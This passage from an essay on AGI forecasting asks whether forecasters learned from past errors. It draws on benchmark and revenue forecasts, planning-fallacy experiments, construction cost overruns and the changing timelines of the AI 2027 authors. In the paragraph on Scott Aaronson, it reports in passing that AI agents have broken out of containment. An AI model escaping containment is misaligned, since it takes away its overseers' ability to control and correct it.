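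The 65% depends on some choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, but averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. They consider these higher figures less informative. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

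*AI 2027* was too early, but it was closer than nearly every panel. It also described the course its team thought most likely, which usually gives an earlier date than the median because a project can be delayed by decades but sped up by only a few years. According to the AI Futures Project, team members Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th out of 413 in the volunteer survey for 2025. They and their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo lost the most ground on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress.

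### Late on benchmarks, early on the economy?

These results suggest that, as a rule, forecasters predict AI capabilities too late and their practical use too early. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly says that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Forecasts about radiologists and driverless cars fit this pattern well.

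AI revenue, however, has grown faster than forecasters expected. The volunteers' forecast for the end of 2025 was about half the actual figure of $30 billion. Part of the shortfall came from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire, but even from the correct one, the growth they expected would have given at most about $19 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had its largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Panelists also underestimated how much workers would use AI, expecting 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 5.7%.

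Forecasts about the wider economy have been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The surge in revenue is consistent with this, because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

The rule also mixes up what was forecast with who forecast it. The job forecasts that were too early came from famous individuals, whose remarks people remember because they were bold, while the benchmark forecasts that were too late were mostly panel medians. A fair test needs the same people to make both kinds of forecast. The volunteers' benchmark forecasts erred in both directions, and their revenue forecast was much too late. The standing panel's forecasts of both kinds were too late. Only the volunteers' forecast of public concern about technology, which they overestimated threefold, fits the rule.

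A narrower claim holds up better, namely that forecasts of AI replacing a whole job are too early. A company can sell AI as soon as it helps with part of someone's work, so revenue can grow quickly while the model still fails at many things. But a hospital can't do without a radiologist until AI or someone else does everything the radiologist did, and patients and regulators accept the change. This claim rests on a few famous cases, so it is only a plausible guess.

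### Benchmarks are not AGI

Most of the forecasts that were too late were about tests, and a machine can do very well on tests without being able to do most people's work. Benchmarks have clear answers and quick feedback, and companies train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose tidy problems are very different from research in a codebase of millions of lines. Someone could therefore expect high scores and still expect AGI to take decades. This is roughly the view of Ege Erdil, who wrote the essay on Moravec's paradox.

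The scored forecasts partly support this objection, since accuracy on next year's benchmarks doesn't yet show whose date for AGI to trust. Among the 2025 volunteers, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the coming year about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

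In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) dismisses the objection. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said they would pay attention once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved a Millennium problem. Both have now happened, and he complains that people deny ever having doubted that they would and name some new feat that would really count.

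Aaronson is relying on memory, but researchers in the 2023 survey did expect AI to need 27 years to solve such a problem, slightly longer than the 24 years they gave HLMI. AI solved one in about three years. Either HLMI is much closer than they thought or mathematics needs less general ability than they thought, and the evidence doesn't settle which. The founders similarly overestimated how much general ability chess needs.

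Forecasts that are too late for most tasks also needn't be too late for HLMI, because HLMI arrives only when a machine can do the last task. If AI masters 31 of the 32 tasks ten years earlier than forecast and the final one ten years later, HLMI comes late. The 2016 forecasts that proved too early were mainly for video games, laundry and telephone banking, and tasks like these may be what delays HLMI. Researchers could barely predict the order in which AI would master tasks, so they are unlikely to know which will be last. If AGI means AI that can do cognitive work, physical tasks matter less, so the forecasts that were too late for mathematics and programming carry more weight.

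These errors are still weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nearly all of them date from 2022 to 2026 and come from failing to anticipate how rapidly language models would improve, so they are closer to two or three independent errors than to dozens. Simon's predictions similarly failed together when his programs stopped improving. If progress slowed now, forecasters who have just learned to extend the fast trend would start making forecasts that are too early.

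The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. The 1% looks much too low, because several researchers are already saying in 2026 that AGI has arrived.

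## Does knowing that past estimates were too short lengthen new ones?

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AGI, but psychologists have compared many people's predictions of when they would finish ordinary tasks, such as essays, with when they actually finished. The experiments suggest that knowing about past lateness rarely lengthens a new estimate by itself. Estimates get longer when someone makes people apply the record to the task at hand, or when a rule adds extra time. Those estimates are less biased, but often no more accurate.

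### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the Pentagon's research agency that they published in a journal in 1979. They wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even when they have often missed their own schedules. The fallacy is to feel sure that a project will go to plan while knowing that most similar ones ran late. Wishful thinking explains some cases, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that the error is common even when people are penalized for underestimating.

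They explained it by distinguishing information about the case at hand, such as the plot and style of a new novel, from the distribution of outcomes in similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. A planner who uses only the first kind of information, imagining the steps of the project and adding up the time, is taking what people now call the inside view. The outside view is to ask how long such projects usually take.

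The inside view tends to produce short estimates because a delay can be likely even when each possible cause is unlikely. A building will be finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. If there are ten such problems, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Planners who know this often add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they rarely added enough, because people don't move far from their original estimate.

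They also compared such errors to visual illusions. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal still sees one as longer. Knowing about the illusion only helps them recognize when to distrust their eyes.

Hofstadter's law makes a similar point as a joke. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which Alfred's *planning fallacy* quotes, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a task "always takes longer than you expect", even if you take the law into account. His example was computer chess, where a champion program was once thought to be ten years away and ten years later still seemed more than ten years away. The law describes people who allow extra time for delays, but not enough. It can't be literally true, since someone who allows far too much time will finish early. Hofstadter himself erred in the other direction on chess, guessing in the same book that a program able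 to beat everyone would need general intelligence, which Deep Blue did not have.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman illustrated the planning fallacy with a story about himself. In the 1970s he put together a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Yet Fox's own written estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and the schools never used the course.

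This is weak evidence because it is one project, remembered by a man whose theory it supports. But it does illustrate the theory, since Fox knew the relevant record and didn't think of it until someone asked.

### Late theses

Kahneman and Tversky had little experimental evidence about planning in 1977. Buehler, Griffin and Ross provided more with five studies of Canadian psychology students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

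In the first, they telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students predicted 34 days on average. The 33 who finished before the records ended took an average of 55.5 days, and only 30% of the whole group met their own prediction. The students had also predicted when they would submit if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". Those predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

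The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). Someone who knew the size of the error could have removed the average bias by multiplying every prediction by about 1.6.

The students' worst-case dates were much less biased than their best guesses, but no more accurate. The average size of the error was about 23 days for both. To see how this can happen, suppose one student finishes ten days later than predicted and another exactly on time. Their errors average five days. If both had allowed five more days, one would have been five days late and the other five days early, so the bias would be gone but the errors would still average five days. Adding the same margin to every forecast can therefore remove a group's overall optimism without helping anyone tell which projects will be late.

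To test whether the students were only trying to impress the interviewer, Buehler and colleagues asked another 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. The warning made no difference, so the students seem to have believed their predictions. The school tasks that students finished took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and chores such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been 74% certain of meeting their predictions for school tasks, but they met only 37% of them.

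In a third study, 78 students recorded themselves thinking aloud while they estimated when they would finish an assignment. In the 67 audible recordings, 71% of the average student's thoughts were plans for the task, such as which day to start typing. Only 3% concerned problems that might come up. Past experience accounted for 7%, mostly past successes. Past problems made up about 1%.

When asked, the students could recall and explain a time they had missed their own prediction and a time a friend had. Raters found that the students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for their friends'. If a student blames his own lateness on a broken printer and his friend's on procrastination, he has reason to expect only the friend to be late again. Explaining past failures this way may keep them from affecting people's plans, although the students chose which occasions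 to describe and may have picked unusual ones.

### Remembering the record and applying it

The fourth study comes closest to directly testing whether knowing about past errors helps. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Students in the control group only predicted when they would finish. Those in the recall group first reported how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were told to keep this in mind.

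The third group also had to connect the record to the new task. Before making their prediction, they worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they finished as close to the deadline as usual, then wrote a plausible story, based on their past experience, of how that could happen. The computer recorded when everyone actually finished.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by the predicted time |
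|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recall only | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recall and connection | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recall alone had no measurable effect. Students in that group had just written that they typically finished about a day before the deadline, yet they predicted finishing as early as the control group did. Connecting past experience to the new prediction removed the average bias but didn't make the errors smaller. As with the thesis students' worst-case dates, some predictions had become too long, and these offset the ones that were still too short.

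The details don't fit very well with the idea that the third group had learned from the past. Their predictions had no significant correlation with the record they had just reported, and only one in eight mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts. The exercise also made them imagine a slower outcome, which might have lengthened their estimates even without any history. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two effects because no group wrote a story about a slower outcome without also recalling the past.

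Later work suggests that people can produce longer estimates without knowing how past ones turned out. *Backward planning* describes experiments in which people who planned in reverse from the finished task predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards, apparently because the unfamiliar order made them notice obstacles.

Relying completely on their past record would also have been a mistake. If the students had assumed that they would finish a day or so before the deadline, as usual, they would have predicted about nine days on average, but the tutorial took them less than seven. They were right to expect this task to go faster than their past ones, but they overestimated how much faster.

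### Memories that are too short

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed a different explanation in 2005. People may consult their memories of similar tasks but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. Someone who took ten hours to write an essay but remembers taking eight will predict eight for the next one, even if they are not optimistic.

Experiments with origami support this. Students who had never folded a certain paper rabbit predicted that folding three would take about 20 minutes, but they needed only 11. Other students folded three first and then estimated that it had taken 10 minutes, when it had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment, students who had already folded some rabbits slightly underestimated how long the next three would take. If the planning fallacy came only from imagining a smooth future, beginners should have underestimated the most, since they had no memories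 of the task to correct their predictions with.

These tasks are much shorter than a thesis, and task length seems to matter. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, tested tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both in memory and in prediction. These results shouldn't be extrapolated to decades, but they show that people don't always underestimate.

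If people underestimate because they misremember how long past tasks took, telling them the real times should help. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld tested this in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (2008). In the first two, students learned how long they had taken on a similar task before predicting how long they would need to count paper or write an essay. In the third, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned the average time that others had taken. The information made predictions more accurate in all three experiments.

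This is a better result than Buehler and colleagues obtained, where the bias disappeared but the errors stayed the same size, probably because a measured time for a nearly identical task is much better information than a vague memory of past assignments. The two explanations are compatible, as Roy and colleagues accept, because a person can misremember the past and also ignore it.

The quality of the record of past projects matters, as well as whether people use it. Many organisations don't have a good one. Studies of software companies have found that the people who estimate new projects rarely know how long earlier ones took.

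### Seeing the error in other people

People might also know that forecasters are usually too optimistic but think they are exceptions themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people think this way about many biases. They described eight biases to a class of 24 Stanford students, including taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

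In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this. When asked how an objective measure would rate them, only 24% of the 79 said it would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. The other 60 defended their ratings. Many of them may have been right, since roughly half of the 91 may really have been better than average, but on that assumption at least 14 of the 60 were wrong.

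Pronin and colleagues found a different result for the planning fallacy. The 30 students they asked rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to it, to procrastination, or to fear of public speaking. People notice these failings because they eventually miss a deadline. But the researchers, who had their own late manuscripts in mind, remarked that admitting the error afterwards didn't appear to protect anyone from repeating it.

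Small samples may partly explain that exception. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one replication of the study, from 2021, with a mixed outcome. People rated themselves less biased than others by a full standard deviation, a large effect, but also less prone to the three ordinary failings by about a third of a standard deviation. In one of its American samples, of 303 people, the gap for the planning fallacy was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale, compared with an average of 1.15 for the eight biases. So people do exempt themselves from the planning fallacy, only somewhat less than from the other biases on average.

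A blind spot may therefore help the fallacy persist, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. People can know they are usually late and still not expect to be late on the current task, like the students who recalled their record and then ignored it.

Professionals get more practice than students, but practice doesn't necessarily help. In 2009 the software researchers Magne Jørgensen and Tanja Gruschke had 20 professionals estimate and then complete the same five programming tasks. After each task, half of them spent at least 30 minutes analysing their estimate and what they could learn from it. This group's later estimates were no more accurate than the other group's, and their assessments of their own uncertainty were no more realistic.

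A follow-up with 83 professionals found that they judged uncertainty a little more realistically after seeing feedback on other people's estimates than after seeing the same feedback presented as being about their own. This fits the students' explanations for lateness, because people see a colleague's overrun as evidence about software projects but attribute their own to bad luck.

### Corrections that don't depend on insight

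Training forecasters is the mildest alternative to hoping that they will correct themselves. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people one session with either an instructional video or a computer game that gave them practice and feedback. The game reduced the biases it covered by at least 32% on tests taken immediately afterwards, and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by around 19% each time. The biases included the blind spot and the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, but not the planning fallacy. The results mostly show that people got better at questions designed to reveal these biases.

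Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparable past cases, improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts, measured by Brier score, by 6 to 11% in each of four years. The gain is modest, but the forecasts were about real events that the forecasters didn't control.

Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a more mechanical procedure. An expert first chooses a reference class of similar cases and works out the distribution of their outcomes. The expert then makes an intuitive estimate and judges how well such estimates usually predict the outcome. The less predictive they are, the further the expert moves the estimate towards the class average. Suppose that similar theses took 60 days on average and a student's plan says 30. If the correlation between such plans and the results is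 0.5, the corrected forecast is 60 + 0.5 × (30 − 60), or 45 days. If the correlation is zero, the student should ignore the plan and forecast 60 days. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

It found a practical use in large construction projects, which reliably run late and over budget. The Sydney Opera House was due in 1963 for $7 million, and a reduced version opened in 1973 for $102 million. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* reports that many public and private projects still fall short, even though managers now know more and have better tools.

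The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on large projects. In a 2002 paper, he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than planners estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. The overruns had not shrunk over the 70 years the data covered. If planners had learned from their predecessors' errors, the later overruns should have been smaller.

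The British Treasury responded to evidence like this by setting the adjustment itself instead of leaving it to planners. Since 2003 its guidance has told departments to add a percentage to their estimates to correct for "optimism bias". For an unusual civil engineering project, departments start by adding up to 66% to the cost and 25% to the time, and can reduce these figures if they show they have dealt with particular risks. In 2004 the transport department adopted figures that Flyvbjerg had helped to derive from past projects. A railway planner had to add 40% to the budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance.

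These uplifts lengthen and enlarge estimates by design, but it is harder to establish whether they make them accurate. An early test was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters' basic estimate was £255 million, and the 57% uplift raised it to £400 million. The line that the city built over much of the same route opened in 2014 and cost about £776 million. Inflation and a long dispute with the contractors explain part of the difference, but even the raised estimate was far too low. But in a 2016 study of construction projects, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke found that reference-class forecasts predicted cost and duration better than two standard methods did.

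Critics question whether overruns show a bias at all. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's comparisons start from early estimates, and that much of the later growth reflects changes in what people decided to build. If a town plans a two-lane road and then builds four lanes, the extra cost isn't a forecasting error. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that choosing between projects could produce overruns even if every estimate were honest and unbiased. Estimates that happen to be too low make a project look like good value, so the approved projects will tend to be the ones with low estimates. (Selection may affect AGI researchers' forecasts in much the same way.)

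Flyvbjerg blamed deception more than psychology, arguing that promoters understate costs to win approval. If he is right, planners may have learned that low estimates get projects built, so the 70 years without improvement don't show that they failed to learn. Imposing an uplift would still make sense, at least until promoters lower their estimates to offset it.

### Other people's tasks

Both the uplifts and the measured times in Roy's experiments came from finished cases. *Planning Fallacy*, a forum essay that strongly recommends the outside view, limits its advice to tasks broadly similar to a class of earlier projects. Kahneman and Tversky likewise called some forecasts "essentially unique" because hardly any relevant record exists. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. The date of AGI looks like another such forecast.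 A forecaster can compare AGI with other ambitious technologies, as Davidson did, but there are no completed AGI projects from which to calculate an uplift.

The student experiments also measured a different kind of error. The computer tutorial took only an hour of work, but students with a one-week deadline finished it after 4.3 days on average, and students with a two-week deadline after 9.1 days. They had mostly misjudged when they would get round to it. AGI forecasters are uncertain about how much work there is and what kind, which has little to do with waiting for a deadline.

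Most importantly, the planning fallacy concerns a person's own tasks. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when members of the control group would finish the tutorial. These observers saw each member's own prediction, along with that member's plans, past record or both. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the members had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers overestimated the time by 1.7 days and the members underestimated it by 1.3, but the difference in accuracy wasn't significant.

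The observers paid more attention to the past. About 70% of those who had someone's record mentioned it in their reasoning, compared with 2% of the people doing the task. But the records weren't the only reason for their caution, since observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days. More than half of those observers thought of things that could go wrong, while only a tenth of the people making the plans did.

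These observers were too pessimistic partly because the students finished the tutorial sooner than their record implied. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to underestimate the completion time instead when a task finished later than similar past tasks had. An observer who relies on the record will predict badly when progress speeds up or slows down.

Most people who forecast AGI are predicting the work of thousands of strangers, which makes them more like the observers than the thesis students. A researcher answering a survey about HLMI has no plan for building it and no deadline to meet. The founders fell between the two, because Simon's chess forecast was partly about the kind of program he and his colleagues were writing. Today, the forecasters most like the thesis students are chief executives who say their own companies will build AGI within three years.

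## Have AI forecasters who knew the record corrected for it?

Nobody has run an experiment that tells some AGI forecasters about past errors and keeps others ignorant of them. The best substitute is to look at what informed forecasters did. AI researchers as a group became much more careful in the 1970s, and a few individuals have published enough forecasts over time to show how their predicted dates changed. Most of them revised their dates at some point, but usually for reasons that would also have persuaded someone who didn't know about the past errors.

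### Fewer dates after 1973

Between the early 1970s and the 1990s, researchers published very few predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks they had learned to guard against exaggeration. Older researchers realised during the 1970s that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality", and some later warned younger colleagues not to overclaim.

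John McCarthy later replaced a deadline with a very wide range that depended on breakthroughs nobody could schedule. By Moravec's account, he hoped in 1963 to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years. A 1977 article quotes him as expecting it to take "five to 500 years" and to require conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

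In 1984, near the peak of the expert systems boom, senior researchers on a panel urged the field to remember its earlier predictions. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and that the disappointment would be disastrous. He wanted to prevent an "AI winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The panel is good evidence that knowing the record can change what people say, because it took place when money was plentiful and researchers could profit from optimism.

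McDermott's description also suggests why the lesson might fade. The uneasy people were the ones who had lived through the earlier disappointment, and a field that grows quickly soon consists mostly of people who haven't. The AI winter came despite the panel's worries, but those worries were about the hype around expert systems, and nobody on the panel was correcting a date for AGI.

Researchers had turned cautious by 1973, before most of the famous forecasts had failed. Neither Simon's date of 1980 nor Minsky's "generation" had passed, which makes it harder to credit the failed predictions for the caution. By then, researchers had seen their own programs work on simplified problems and stall on larger ones, which would have made even a researcher who had never heard of Simon's predictions more cautious.

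### Did they overcorrect?

Forecasters embarrassed by predictions that were too early may add too many years to their next ones. To show that AI researchers did this, we would need forecasts that were too late and evidence that fear of repeating the old mistake caused the error. Many forecasts for exam scores and mathematics since 2022 have been too late, but there is much less evidence about why. Todd blames his own late forecasts on two mistakes about trends, neither of which involved the history of AI.

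But others applied the historical lesson to him. When he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. Nineteen months later he concluded that he had underestimated the rate of progress.

Nobody can yet say whether forecasters who knew the record corrected for it when predicting AGI itself, because the median dates from the later surveys are still in the future. The surveys also don't show a clear shift towards caution after the 1970s, since the median in Michie's 1972 poll was already fifty years.

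The clearest example of a deliberate correction comes from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 his median date for AGI was about 2060. He explains in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that he was applying a rule of thumb that people interested in AI are selected for short timelines or biased toward them. AI Impacts' argument about selection supports this correction.

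Lifland didn't keep his 2021 forecast for long. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two of the benchmarks in that year's tournament, and he moved his median to 2050. By April 2025 it was 2031. If his recent dates are about right, discounting the views of AI enthusiasts made his 2021 forecast worse, but that forecast will have been right if AGI turns out to be forty years away.

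### Good, Legg and Kurzweil

I. J. Good published two more forecasts between his 1959 guess of twenty years and his 1970 forecast of "c. 1994 ± 10". In 1962 he predicted 1978, arguing that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a human baby would probably cost many times more, and a baby Newton a small percentage more than that. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

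In 1962 Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine was 1978. In 1965 he said only that one was more likely than not before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, so it had moved sixteen years later in eight years. He can't have changed it because of a missed deadline, since 1978 was still eight years away.

By 1970 Good had learned that the machine would take longer than he had thought, but apparently not that he was bad at guessing how long, and his confidence had hardly changed. In 1959 he guessed a wait of 13 to 30 years, and in 1970 he guessed 14 to 34.

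Shane Legg has barely moved his date. In a December 2009 blog post, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, he expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he announced that he was leaving the prediction unchanged, but he had widened his range. The 2009 interval left roughly a 5% chance of a date after 2036, while in a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of one after 2050. The record of failed forecasts is a reason to use a wider range, and he widened his without giving up the early dates.

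Two of Legg's intermediate predictions were too early. He had expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

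The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg still gives even odds for 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would match the best human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. He has kept the same date for some sixteen years if his earlier "human level" meant minimal AGI, but has moved it several years later if he meant full AGI.

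The futurist Ray Kurzweil has likewise kept to 2029 since the late 1990s. Neither man added years to his forecast to correct for earlier forecasts that had been too early. They may still have considered the record, since a forecaster can know about past errors and think his own reasoning avoids them. Both forecasts will soon be easy to check, and if AGI arrives when they predicted, the forecasters who corrected least for past errors will have been the most accurate.

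### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have left the most complete record of their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The oldest entries are rough because Lifland reconstructed them from forecasts on other questions. The last row is also approximate because it was calculated by subtracting a reported shift of about a year and a half.

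| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2020 | 2050, then 2030 by November | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

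Kokotajlo had some reason to trust his own forecasts. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate, though the blog's author also helped to write *AI 2027*. Among its errors, the post lists one prediction that was too early, a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear, and two that were too late. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, and American limits on chip exports came more than a year sooner.

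Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later in 2025. Kokotajlo said in February that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had convinced him to allow extra time for the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that a slowdown in one kind of training had probably shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved his forecast after correcting errors in the team's forecasting model, and again when a new version gave later dates. Newspapers reported these changes as a retreat from 2027, but the AI Futures Project objects that several newspapers compared the old *most likely* year with a new *median*. Kokotajlo's median did shift later, by nearly three years.

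The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI would need to manage three-year tasks before it could take over a leading company's programming. He cut this to one year based on his impression of one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

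The largest move came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the team member with the shortest timelines, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at only 50%. Team members now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Their main evidence was a report published five days before the update.

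### Why this time might be different

One argument for trusting recent forecasters more than the founders is that progress is now easier to measure. Simon had a handful of programs and no way to tell how fast they were improving. Forecasters can now plot test scores, task lengths and revenue over several years and extend the curves.

They also find out quickly when they are wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of *AI 2027* within ten months of publishing it and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at that pace, AI's rapid climb from automating programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group has revised its forecasts in both directions within two years, so it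 is at least not repeating a fixed prediction.

The most important difference, if it is real, is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the team to revise its forecast in November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The METR team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

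Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then extended the trends in several simple ways, using measures such as programmers' own reports of how much AI helps them and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these methods predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the slowest predicted one in mid-2028. Some assume that AI won't speed up research any further, so their dates could be too late.

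### Earlier generations had reasons too

None of these arguments is entirely new. Moravec and Waltz also extended a measured trend in computing power, and Moravec's trend held up even though humanlike machines did not appear on schedule. Good argued that AI would accelerate its own development in his first forecast, in 1959. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". METR has since tried to measure this effect, which Good had only imagined.

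The measurement is uncertain, however. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which would be almost no change, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

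The trend in task length has its own problems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the growth will speed up, and the answer can change the forecast date dramatically. Task length may also be becoming a less reliable measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for METR that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

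So the curve is objective, but the forecaster still has to decide what point on it counts as AGI.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast something like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years some twenty months later. The commenter compares this to Elon Musk, who has promised full self-driving within about a year almost every year since 2015. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough can reasonably keep predicting the same number of years. But anyone who claims to be extending a steady trend should keep predicting roughly the same date, as Legg has, and explain why if it slips.

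### Moving together

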